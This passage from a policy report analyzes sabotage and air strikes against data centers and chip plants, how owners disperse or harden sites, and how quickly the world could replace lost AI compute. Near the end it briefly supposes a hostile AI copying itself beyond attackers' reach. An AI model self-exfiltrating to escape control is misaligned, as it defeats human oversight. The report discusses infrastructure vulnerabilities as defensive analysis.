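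The Berlin attack cut off far more people. On January 3, 2026, arsonists damaged power cables in the city's southwest, leaving about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses without electricity. About 10,000 of the households had power again within a day, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. The last 19,900 had to wait until January 7, DW (2026) reports. It was the city's longest outage since 1945. Hospitals kept running on generators.

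A far-left group called Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility for the Berlin fire and named the energy demand of AI among its reasons. ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, attributes at least 13 attacks to the group since 2011, including one in 2024 that stopped production at Tesla's German factory for several days. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation into the fire. OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) reported on January 9 that police had not detained anyone for it or for the group's earlier attacks. OSW expected the outage to lead to a tougher version of a pending German bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure assess their risks and plan for sabotage.

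### Attacks on data centers

The best-documented American plot against a data center was by Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. Gizmodo reports that a reader of an online forum saw his posts and alerted the FBI. Agents arrested him on April 8, 2021, after he collected what he thought were explosives from an undercover FBI employee, and a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison that October. According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". He badly overestimated the effect of destroying one building. Yandex, for example, kept its main services running in reduced form after strikes on three of its data centers.

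Successful attacks have been rare. RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (September 2025) found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure. The most damaging recent attack on a data center took place during Nepal's 2025 protests. A crowd set fire to a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025).

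On the night before October 18, 2026, a fire broke out on the grounds of the Delska data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, where SpaceX keeps equipment for its Starlink satellite network. A guard quickly put it out, and no service stopped. German police arrested two suspects five days later. Lithuanian police believe the same men destroyed three Starlink antennas in Bulgaria and that others connected to them attacked Starlink equipment in Poland, according to The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries*. The arsonists were probably targeting the satellite equipment, not the servers. Mediafax's *Doi bărbați, arestați în Germania pentru tentativa de incendiere a echipamentelor Starlink* reports that Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia, but that investigators had not established that Moscow was directly responsible.

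In Amsterdam, activists from Extinction Rebellion tried to damage the foundations of a 78-megawatt data center under construction. The builder said the activists had not damaged the foundations or delayed the work, according to 24tv.ua's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft*.

Threats are much more common than attacks. The Soufan Center (2026) found that sabotage of data centers was the most frequent threat in its survey of online hostility to AI. The two American attacks that drew the most attention in 2026 were on people's homes. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) recounts that in April someone shot at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and days later a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) analyzes such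 cases for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Nobody died in either attack, and the think tank found no sign of a coordinated campaign, according to *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (Exame, 2026).

American officials and companies are nevertheless worried. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) cites a survey in which 61% of professionals called physical security a leading threat to data centers, up from 40% in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* describes leaked documents suggesting that federal and local agencies are looking for "anti-tech extremism". AI industry groups also want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Unnamed sources in Boguslaw's *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*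 (2026) think this would mainly increase surveillance of the industry's critics. Their objection has some force, since most opposition to data centers is peaceful and there have been few actual attacks.

### Stuxnet

Software can also break machines. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, the plant where Iran enriched most of its uranium. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted making it.

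The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That estimate fits international inspectors' reports, which show that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 early the next year, then returned to about 4,800 by November 2010. Some of the machines may have failed for other reasons, because this model broke down often.

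Iran's output of enriched uranium held up and even rose during 2010, despite the loss of centrifuges, because the remaining ones worked better. American officials still claimed a delay of 18 months to two years, according to the journalist David Sanger. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka looked at what the plant actually produced and argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that there was little evidence of such a large effect. Officials had instead compared Iran's progress with what they thought it would have achieved without the worm, which nobody can observe.

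Iran recovered from Stuxnet within about a year because it had spare centrifuges and could build more. A chipmaker couldn't replace EUV scanners that way. But Stuxnet was a state operation that took years and worked against one particular kind of plant, so it doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a chip plant.

### The virus at TSMC

On the evening of August 3, 2018, a virus began to spread through TSMC's plants in Taiwan. It was a variant of WannaCry, which had infected computers around the world the year before. TSMC blamed a mistake made while installing software for a new tool and found no sign that anyone had targeted the company.

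About 80% of the affected tools were working again two days later, and TSMC announced a full recovery on August 6. It first expected to lose about 3% of the quarter's sales, or roughly $250 million, but made up most of the delayed deliveries. It eventually recorded a loss of NT$2.6 billion (about $85 million).

The cost and recovery time were close to those of the April 2024 earthquake, which also stopped tools in several plants at once but broke very few. Spare tools offer little protection against a virus if they run the same software as the originals. The industry responded with SEMI E187, a 2022 standard that TSMC helped write. It sets security requirements for new chipmaking tools.

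### How sabotage compares with air strikes

Saboteurs on the ground have mostly hit one site at a time. Air strikes have affected more sites in less time, as in the campaigns in Ukraine and Russia. Malware can reach many sites at once, as the virus at TSMC did, but it seldom breaks equipment.

Saboteurs also find it harder to attack the same site again, because guards and police watch it more closely after the first attack and a team on the ground has to get past them. Vulkangruppe's 13 known attacks hit different targets at a rate of less than one a year, whereas bombers hit the German oil plant at Leuna repeatedly. To keep a data center or chip plant closed for long, saboteurs would have to destroy something slow to replace in their first attack.

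The main advantage of sabotage is deniability. A missile or a long-range drone usually leaves little doubt about which country sent it, and Russia publicly defended its strikes on data centers. A fire might be an accident, and an arsonist might be an activist, a criminal or a foreign agent. After the Berlin attack, some media speculated that a foreign state was involved, though German security services thought this unlikely. Deniability also makes sabotage less useful as a deterrent, because a rival may not know who carried out the attack or what would prevent the next one.

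Saboteurs run a much greater risk of arrest than someone who launches a drone from another country. States can reduce their own risk by recruiting others. Romanian officials say that Russian operatives coerced three men into setting a fire near an arms company in September 2026. Police have arrested two of the men, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage network behind Romanian arson attack, officials say*. The operatives face little danger as long as they stay in Russia.

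The known cases suggest that plotters who need outside help are more likely to be caught. Pendley needed someone to supply explosives, and the Vilnius suspects worked in a network that police in several countries were already investigating. Vulkangruppe's cells work independently, which makes them hard to trace. There are too few cases to estimate a reliable arrest rate, and prosecutors are much more likely to publicize a plot they stopped than one they missed.

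### What the public record misses

Small attacks often get no attention, and GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, says most attacks on AI-related targets stay low-profile. If most of the overlooked attacks are failures or minor vandalism, sabotage is even less effective than the known cases suggest.

But governments may have classified some serious cases, and owners may have mistaken others for accidents. Iranian engineers reportedly blamed faulty parts or their own mistakes when Stuxnet was breaking their centrifuges. An owner would struggle to hide a long outage at a public cloud region, because customers would notice. A data center that only trains one company's AI models has no outside customers, so it could lose weeks of work without the public knowing.

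### Gladstone AI's claim

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security, thinks the danger is much greater than the known attacks suggest. Harris and Harris (2025) claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for more than six months. They visited a large AI data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals.

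A special forces operator said the attack would cost less than $20,000, provided the attackers had all the necessary parts. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security replied, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for the whole report, but they cite only these two for the attack's cost and the length of the outage.

The method, the equipment and much of the security chief's answer are redacted, reasonably, because publishing them could help an attacker. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the owner had spares, whether part of the site could have kept running or how likely the attack was to succeed. The cost estimate may also leave out training and planning.

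An outage of six months is believable, since Amazon's sites in the Gulf took longer than that to recover from air strikes. It is less clear whether a small team could cause one so cheaply. At Metcalf, attackers damaged 17 large transformers, but the substation was working again in 27 days. The security chief presumably knew his site well, but he was guessing about an event that had never happened there. Even if he was right, the problem may not last, because Harris and Harris say simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

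Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relays a warning that the newest sites under construction were probably vulnerable too. It also relays an account of a real attack on a similar data center that failed but could have shut it for months. The account doesn't name the site, and no other public source seems to confirm it. The replies in the article don't settle the matter, because they concern theft rather than sabotage. OpenAI called the report's claims about its own security outdated, while Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies agreed that American AI companies were poorly defended against Chinese spies.

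*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The group ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority, though it didn't make the top six for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but the conflicts they disclose mostly concern testing, auditing and monitoring, not deterrence. The ranking reflects these experts' concerns but doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and it groups sabotage with theft, which is much better documented.

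Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. Harris and Harris accept that no data center can be impenetrable, but they want security good enough that the United States could at least identify an attacker and credibly threaten to retaliate. Identifying an attacker may be difficult even after a very public attack like the one on Metcalf, for which nobody has been charged.

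## How owners and governments protect or disperse their sites

After the air strikes of 2026, owners and governments put more effort into spreading data and computing power across several sites than into making single buildings hard to destroy. Their choices are useful evidence of what works, because people who have just lost a data center have a strong reason to pay for effective protection. But they also buy what is quick to get or reassures customers, and some of what they have announced doesn't exist yet.

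### The redesign of the UAE's AI campus

The UAE planned to put 5 gigawatts of AI data centers on one 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi, nearly five times the capacity of the largest AI site in operation. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials began to reconsider soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf states. Four of the article's six unnamed sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

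Officials are considering building some of the data centers underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three people said designers were adding interceptors and jamming equipment. Another expected blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

None of this is final. Reuters couldn't establish how close officials were to a new plan, or how the changes would affect the project's cost and schedule. G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, said work was going as planned and the details were under continuous review. Some later coverage left out this uncertainty. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, for example, treats the single campus as already abandoned.

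The first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, will probably stay where it is, with some added protection. At 1 gigawatt, it would be about as large as the biggest AI site operating today. Officials are unlikely to think the site is safe, since Iran's armed forces publicly threatened it in April. They are probably leaving it there because moving a site already under construction costs much more than redrawing a plan.

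### Russia's pressure on owners

Russia began pressing owners to protect their sites six weeks before the first strike on Yandex. On August 24, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government take temporary control of important infrastructure if the owner protects it poorly against drones or repairs it too slowly. The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets* (2026) reports that the state property agency would normally run the site. The agency couldn't sell the site, but the decree doesn't limit how long the agency could control it. The decree covers communications facilities and anything else the authorities consider particularly important, which could easily include data centers.

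Meduza's *Putin’s decree allowing the state to take over companies* (2026) reports that First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the decree does not nationalize companies or change their ownership. For an owner who loses control indefinitely, the practical effect might be similar.

In the weeks after the October strikes, operators were still protecting their sites according to their own understanding and budgets, Kommersant's *Цели обработки данных* (2026) reports. The digital ministry then issued recommendations for all data centers, whether planned, under construction or operating. CNews reports that the ministry asks owners to make existing sites less visible from the air and to protect server halls, cooling and power from blast and fragments.

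The Russian ministry's recommendations set different criteria for three categories of site. The highest category covers data centers whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more, and the lowest covers ordinary corporate ones. The UA.News headline *Russia plans to move its data centers underground due to Ukrainian attacks* overstates the recommendations, since the ministry presents underground construction only as an option for the most important sites.

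### Air and drone defense

Air defense can protect everything at a site, including equipment that has to stand outdoors, but it has to work almost every time. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will get through. If it has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is still 18%.

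Air defenses are also scarce, and data centers compete for them with cities, power stations and military bases. Owners can install nets, barriers and jamming equipment themselves, but in most countries only the armed forces can shoot down missiles. People in the industry told Kommersant that comprehensive protection for a large Russian data center would cost at least hundreds of millions of rubles, or several million dollars.

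Scarce air defenses give owners a reason to keep their data centers close together. After the second strike on Yandex, the company arranged to move some customers to three rival cloud companies. Anton Salov, head of an association of Russian cloud providers, approved of the plan in Kommersant's *«Яндекс» разводит «облака»* (2026), partly because the rivals' data centers were in Moscow, the best-defended place in the country. But one of the three was VK's cloud business, and drones hit a VK data center near St. Petersburg nine days later.

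### Stronger walls and buried halls

Until 2026, most owners worried about intruders and car bombs. A security consultant says in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* that missile protection had not been the top priority. Owners typically installed fences, vehicle barriers, strong doors and blast-proof windows, and few built underground.

Estimates of the cost of stronger protection are fairly consistent, though they may not cover the same work. They come from a 2026 Inc. Russia article, CNews, and The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

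| Measure | Extra cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter walls and protection for servers | 5–7% of the cost of the data center | A company that sells blast-proof panels, in The Washington Post |
| Protective structures on a Russian surface site | 5–10% of the cost of the data center | A consultant at iKS-Consulting, in Inc. Russia |
| Building underground in Russia | 30–40% more than a comparable surface site | The same consultant |
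| Following the Russian ministry's recommendations | Prices for customers up 5–10%, besides inflation | Industry experts, in CNews |

Roman Chustuzian of the investment firm Kama Flow thinks protection is clearly worth the money. In Sia.ru's *ЦОДы защитят от дронов* (2026), he compares an extra cost of 5–10% with the loss of 87% of a site's value and months of downtime. On his figures, protection pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a loss over the site's life by about 6 to 12 percentage points. A reduction of that size seems likely for a large Russian data center in 2026, but much less likely for one in a country at peace.

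An underground hall protects servers better than a surface building does. According to Data Center Richness, governments have used this method since the Cold War, when the United States built a command center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Building underground costs more because owners have to support, waterproof and ventilate the tunnels, provide for firefighting, and lift equipment in and out.

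A buried data center still has to get rid of its heat. Removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every 17 minutes. Few mines have that much cold water, so most large buried data centers would need chillers or cooling towers on the surface. They would also need power lines from outside, and their diesel generators would need fresh air and an exhaust outlet. Damage on the surface could therefore shut the data center down, but the accelerators and the data, which are usually the hardest things to replace, would survive.

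The Russian telecommunications company Rostelecom is discussing an underground data center with the mining company Norilsk Nickel, according to Vedomosti's *«Ростелеком» займется строительством подземных дата-центров* (2026). A Rostelecom manager described burial as the third level of protection, after backup copies and spreading computing over distant sites. Norilsk Nickel has its own power stations and experience working underground. The governor of the Kemerovo region has separately proposed using worked-out coal pits about 300 meters deep, though an open pit would shelter a building's sides but not its roof.

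Such sites will probably remain rare. An independent expert told Inc. Russia that the country might have 5 to 10 of them by 2031, with 5 to 10 megawatts each. Even at the top of both ranges, they would total 100 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest AI site in operation. The Free Press Journal reports that Ukraine's digital minister said her country is also moving digital infrastructure underground, but Ukraine has not said how much.

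### Spare equipment and distant copies

Storing spare equipment away from the site it is meant for keeps the same attack from destroying both. Chustuzian told Kommersant that replacing power and cooling equipment in Russia takes two to six months, while replacing a lost supercomputer under sanctions could take two years.

Data is much cheaper to protect than the sites that hold it. Ukraine began copying government records abroad in 2022, after missiles damaged a government data center. Ukraine lost no data in the strike because it already had backups. *Ucraina a început să mute baze de date sensibile în afara granițelor* reports that officials had moved, or were discussing moving, about 150 registers or their backups, and that some were already in a private cloud in Poland. Some registers held about 1.5 petabytes. Sending that much over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about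 two weeks, so the copy has to be made before an attack.

Government services kept working during the strikes on Kyiv in 2026, even though many data centers there stopped. Digital minister Oksana Ferchuk credits copies kept abroad and underground, according to UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged*. She has an interest in sounding reassuring, and her claim covers only government services. But it fits what happened to Datagroup, which also had backup sites ready.

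Ukraine doesn't want to rely entirely on other countries. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's digital networks top winter priority*, Deputy Minister Vitaliy Balashov says a copy of state data should stay at home. If a system can't recover automatically, its owner must guarantee to restore it within a set number of hours. UA.News' *Ukraine plans to establish a data center abroad to protect government data* reports that Ukraine is also negotiating with Luxembourg and others over a data center abroad with embassy-like status, though it couldn't hold classified data.

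A distant copy of data is useful only if people can reach it. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, argues that Western cloud companies have more than enough capacity for Ukraine's military, but that Russia is attacking the connections to that capacity. A military unit using the data to fight could not tolerate a day of slow connections, though a bank could.

Owners can also overestimate how well copies protect their data. The day after the first strike on Yandex, Oleg Izumrudov, who heads a consortium of Russian data-storage companies, told Kommersant's radio station that Russian data centers could lose 80% of their equipment without losing data, except what hadn't yet synchronized. Yandex lost only part of its capacity but couldn't recover 2.84% of its cloud customers' data.

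### Spare computing power elsewhere

The more sites an owner has, the less spare capacity it needs to survive the loss of any one site without cutting its services. With two equal sites, each must be able to carry the whole load, so the owner buys twice the computing power it needs. With three equal sites it buys 50% extra, and with six only 20%. The spare machines can do work that can wait, such as training, until customers need them.

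Yandex said in November that its engineers were spreading its cloud's computing power across new independent sites in several Russian regions and would keep adding more, according to Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud*. It hasn't said how much capacity the new sites have.

Kommersant puts Yandex's lost capacity at about 115 megawatts, in a Russian market that was already 150 to 200 megawatts short before the attacks. The actual loss was somewhat smaller, because that figure includes all of the Kaluga site, which only partly stopped. Salov estimated that moving a customer whose data was undamaged would take between a few days and a week, but a customer can't move if the other provider is full.

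Some companies want spare machines under their own control. Kommersant reports that demand for private data centers, including ones in shipping containers, was 50% higher from July to October than in the first half of the year. Containers designed for AI supply up to 300 kilowatts, enough for two and a half of Nvidia's densest cabinets. These could keep a company's essential services running but couldn't replace an AI campus.

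### Training one model at several sites

Spreading out a training run is harder because the sites have to keep exchanging results. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. At each step, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter, with one number per parameter. The sites then average their gradients, update their copies of the model and start the next step.

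For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the gradient is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Two sites with a connection of 1 terabit a second in each direction could swap gradients in 16 seconds. If each training step took 20 seconds, much of the exchange could happen while the chips were still calculating. At 100 gigabits a second, the exchange would take 160 seconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time.

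Distance matters less than bandwidth for this exchange. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, a tiny fraction of a 20-second step. But developers also divide the arithmetic within each layer of the model among many chips, which may exchange results thousands of times per step. If each of 10,000 exchanges required a 10-millisecond round trip, the delays would total 100 seconds. Developers therefore keep the chips that share a layer in one building and exchange only gradients between sites.

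Clubic warns that dispersing the UAE campus would slow training or provide less useful computing for the same money. That is true if a single training run has to use all the sites, but they would be at most a few hundred kilometers apart, so the main cost would be fast fiber.

Large developers have already trained models across multiple sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers, according to its 2023 technical report. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. Later that year, Microsoft connected new AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 1,000 kilometers apart, so that they could work on the same training job. All three companies could use private high-capacity networks. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) found it feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run across about two dozen American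 sites.

Much wider dispersal requires the sites to communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. The groups communicated 500 times less than in the usual method and the final model was as good, but the models tested had at most 400 million parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents. The run used several hundred times less computing than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. It is still unclear how well the method would work for the largest models.

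An attack on one site can still stop a training run that is spread across several. If the sites synchronize at every step, losing one stops the others until engineers restart from a checkpoint on the remaining machines. Methods that synchronize only occasionally can cope better with a missing site. In either case, the developer has to prepare the software in advance and will train more slowly after the loss.

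### Chip plants outside Taiwan

A chip company can't back up a plant the way it backs up data, so it has to build another plant to disperse production. TSMC's first plant in Arizona began mass production with a 4-nanometer process in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI processors made there. TSMC originally planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there. Its total capacity for 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer chips and their variants is well over 200,000 wafers a month by industry estimates, so the Arizona plant probably provides around a tenth of that capacity or less.

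As of early 2026, TSMC planned to start 3-nanometer production at its second Arizona plant in 2027. It expected about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips to eventually be in Arizona. Intel began mass production with its most advanced process in Arizona in 2025, but mainly for its own processors.

Japan and Europe add less advanced chipmaking capacity. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, makes chips of 12 nanometers and larger, and the Japanese company Rapidus aims to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips in 2027. TSMC's plant in Dresden, Germany, should also open in 2027 and use processes similar to Kumamoto's. Intel has made fairly advanced processors in Ireland since 2023, but in 2025 it canceled a larger plant in Germany.

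A plant in another country is also only partly independent. When the Arizona plant started making AI processors, TSMC still had to send them to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The new plants also buy their EUV scanners from the same company as the old ones. If Taiwan's plants stopped, the new plants would provide a base for expanding production, but in 2026 they could replace only a small part of the supply of AI processors.

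### Insurance and location

Ordinary property insurance excludes war damage, so an owner who wants war cover must usually buy separate political violence insurance, which often runs for only a year at a time. A data center lasts much longer, so its owner can't be sure of affordable cover throughout its life. After Russia's invasion in 2022, many private insurers stopped offering new war cover in Ukraine, and public bodies such as the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development began sharing the risk.

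Few data center owners publish their insurance premiums, so it is hard to measure how much the strikes of 2026 raised them. At an illustrative rate of 1%, insuring a $30 billion campus would cost $300 million a year. Five years of premiums would total $1.5 billion, as much as hardening the campus if that cost 5% of its value. Insurers also tend to limit how much they could lose in one place, which gives them a reason to prefer several smaller sites. But an insurance payout can't restore lost data or move the owner up the queue for accelerators.

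The strikes have made some Russian companies look for data centers abroad. TechRadar cites reports of growing interest in data centers in Kazakhstan, and The Free Press Journal reports talks about building in countries that Moscow considers friendly. Gulf governments still want data centers in their own countries. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* predicts that they will press ahead because AI is central to their plans for an economy less dependent on oil.

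Russia has been slow to disperse its data centers. In 2023, officials were urging government agencies to keep backups in distant data centers, which experts expected to raise the agencies' IT spending by up to 10%, according to Kommersant's *Серверы распределяют по стране* (2023). Some businesses were also moving data east of the Urals. Three years later, more than 80% of the country's data center capacity was still in the Moscow area, according to the digital minister, cited in ServerNews.

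### One campus or many sites

A single campus is usually cheaper and faster to build than several separate sites. Its owner needs only one set of permits, one main grid connection and one team of guards, and its halls can share spare equipment. A developer can also use the whole campus for one training run without building a long-distance network.

The need for electricity can favor either concentrating data centers or dispersing them. A manager at Rostelecom's data center business told Kommersant that available power is still the main limit on large new sites, ahead of the cost of protection. Places that can supply a gigawatt are rare, so a company that finds one has good reason to use its full capacity. But five places with 200 megawatts each may be easier to find. Epoch AI studied training across many sites for this reason, and Russia's digital minister wants data centers in the Urals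 and Siberia partly because those regions have spare power.

Dispersal helps little against a single hit, which might ruin only one hall of a large campus. It helps more against an attack that cuts power to all the halls at once, or repeated strikes that keep repair crews away from the whole campus. But it also spreads air defenses across more places.

Far from the wars, the largest builders are still concentrating computing capacity in huge sites. The biggest AI site under construction will have more than twice the capacity of the biggest now operating. In *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), PitchBook warns investors that such campuses are becoming more visible and potentially more valuable as military targets. But a company that puts the chance of an attack at 1% or 2% has little financial reason to pay 5% more for protection, and even less to give up a site with a gigawatt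 of power.

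## Whether strikes could stop an AI developer or a hostile AI

Strikes on data centers could set a large AI developer back by months, but the developer would recover if it could still buy chips. Strikes would mostly be useful against a hostile AI before it had copied itself to places the attackers couldn't reach or didn't know about. The effect of a strike depends on who holds the world's AI compute and how fast new chips replace lost ones.

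### Who holds the world's AI compute

Most AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 ended up there, and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts the American share at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

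Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips were equal to about 660,000 H100s, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. With that total, the smuggled chips would add about four percentage points to China's share, bringing it to around 9%, close to the customs-based figure.

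Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data don't cover every owner. These companies rent out much of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. It also estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The last column compares those estimates with Stanford HAI's world total.

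| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five developers used a little over a third of the total. The rest ran advertising systems, cloud customers' work and smaller AI projects, or hadn't been switched on yet.

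Chip production is even more concentrated. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, estimates that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for processors below 10 nanometers in 2022 and projects that its share will fall to 47% by 2032. An earlier report by the same two organizations gave 92% for 2019. Taiwan's current share for AI chips alone is probably above 69%, because TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI, and its plant in Arizona has perhaps a tenth of its advanced capacity.

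This concentration helps defenders as well as attackers, because five companies could switch off 71% of the world's AI compute if they all agreed to. An enemy would have to hit a very large number of buildings to destroy that much.

### How quickly the world would replace lost compute

Suppose strikes destroy a share f of installed compute, and what remains grows by a factor of g a year. After t years, the stock is (1 − f) × gᵗ times its level before the strikes. It is back to that level when this equals 1, which gives

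t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

If strikes destroy 30% and the rest triples every year, t is 0.357/1.099, or about 0.32 years. That is just under four months.

The latest growth rate is somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, replacing the lost 30% would take about four and a half months.

The formula assumes that strikes reduce new installations by the same proportion as the existing stock. This might happen if the victims had less money to spend or nowhere to put new chips. The earlier estimate of five weeks to replace a 10% loss assumed that chip plants and buyers carried on as before. In that case, the replacement time is ln(1 + f)/ln(g), or about 3.3 months for a 30% loss.

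The difference grows with the size of the loss. The table uses growth of 2.6 a year throughout. In the last column, strikes have also cut chip production to a tenth of its earlier level, after which it grows at the usual rate.

| Compute destroyed | New installations fall in proportion | Chip production unaffected | Chip production cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 months | 1.2 months | 9 months |
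| 30% | 4.5 months | 3.3 months | 17 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 5 months | 23 months |
| 90% | 29 months | 8 months | 29 months |

If all chip production stopped for a year, the only replacements available during that year would be chips already in warehouses or on their way to a data center. A world that had lost 30% of its compute would end the year with 27% of what it would otherwise have had. It would return to its old level three to five months after production resumed if the plants restarted at full speed, but the accidents at Naka and elsewhere suggest the plants would restart more slowly.

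Returning to the old level of computing power also doesn't mean catching up with the previous growth path. If new installations fall by 30% along with the existing stock of chips, the world stays 30% below that path indefinitely, a permanent delay of four and a half months. If chip production is unaffected, the shortfall shrinks to about 12% after a year because so many new chips have arrived by then.

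These results depend on what the compute is used for. Epoch AI also measures agentic inference capacity, meaning how many requests the world's chips could handle at once from AI agents working on long tasks. It grew by a factor of 4.6 over the same year, so on this measure the world would make up a 30% loss in under three months. But *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the newest chips, Nvidia's two Blackwell generations, provided about 73% of this capacity and only 50% of raw computing power. Strikes on the newest data halls would therefore remove a larger share of agentic inference capacity than of raw computing power. The measure is theoretical, and in a test with one real model, the newest of these chips reached about half the predicted speed.

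Growth may also slow. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, though it isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips. If growth slowed to 1.5x a year, replacing a 30% loss would take more than ten months.

### One developer instead of the whole world

Attackers would be more likely to target one developer than a random third of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI lost half of its computing power and the rest kept growing at that rate, it would be back to its old level in six months.

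If OpenAI lost half its compute, it might recover much sooner by renting more than by rebuilding. Half of its compute at the end of 2025 was about 5% of the world total, and the companies it rents from and their competitors held far more than that. They would have to break commitments to other customers, by choice or under government order, but they wouldn't need to build anything. OpenAI could also choose which work to cut. In 2025 it used roughly half its compute for research and training and half for serving around a billion users. A developer with that split could keep its research going by turning customers away, though it would lose revenue and might lose those customers for good.

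In Russia, by contrast, Yandex couldn't easily have replaced the supercomputers it moved. China is somewhere in between. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. A Chinese developer that lost a third of its chips might therefore take much longer to replace them than an American one, unless it could rent compute abroad or smuggle in more chips.

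### The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

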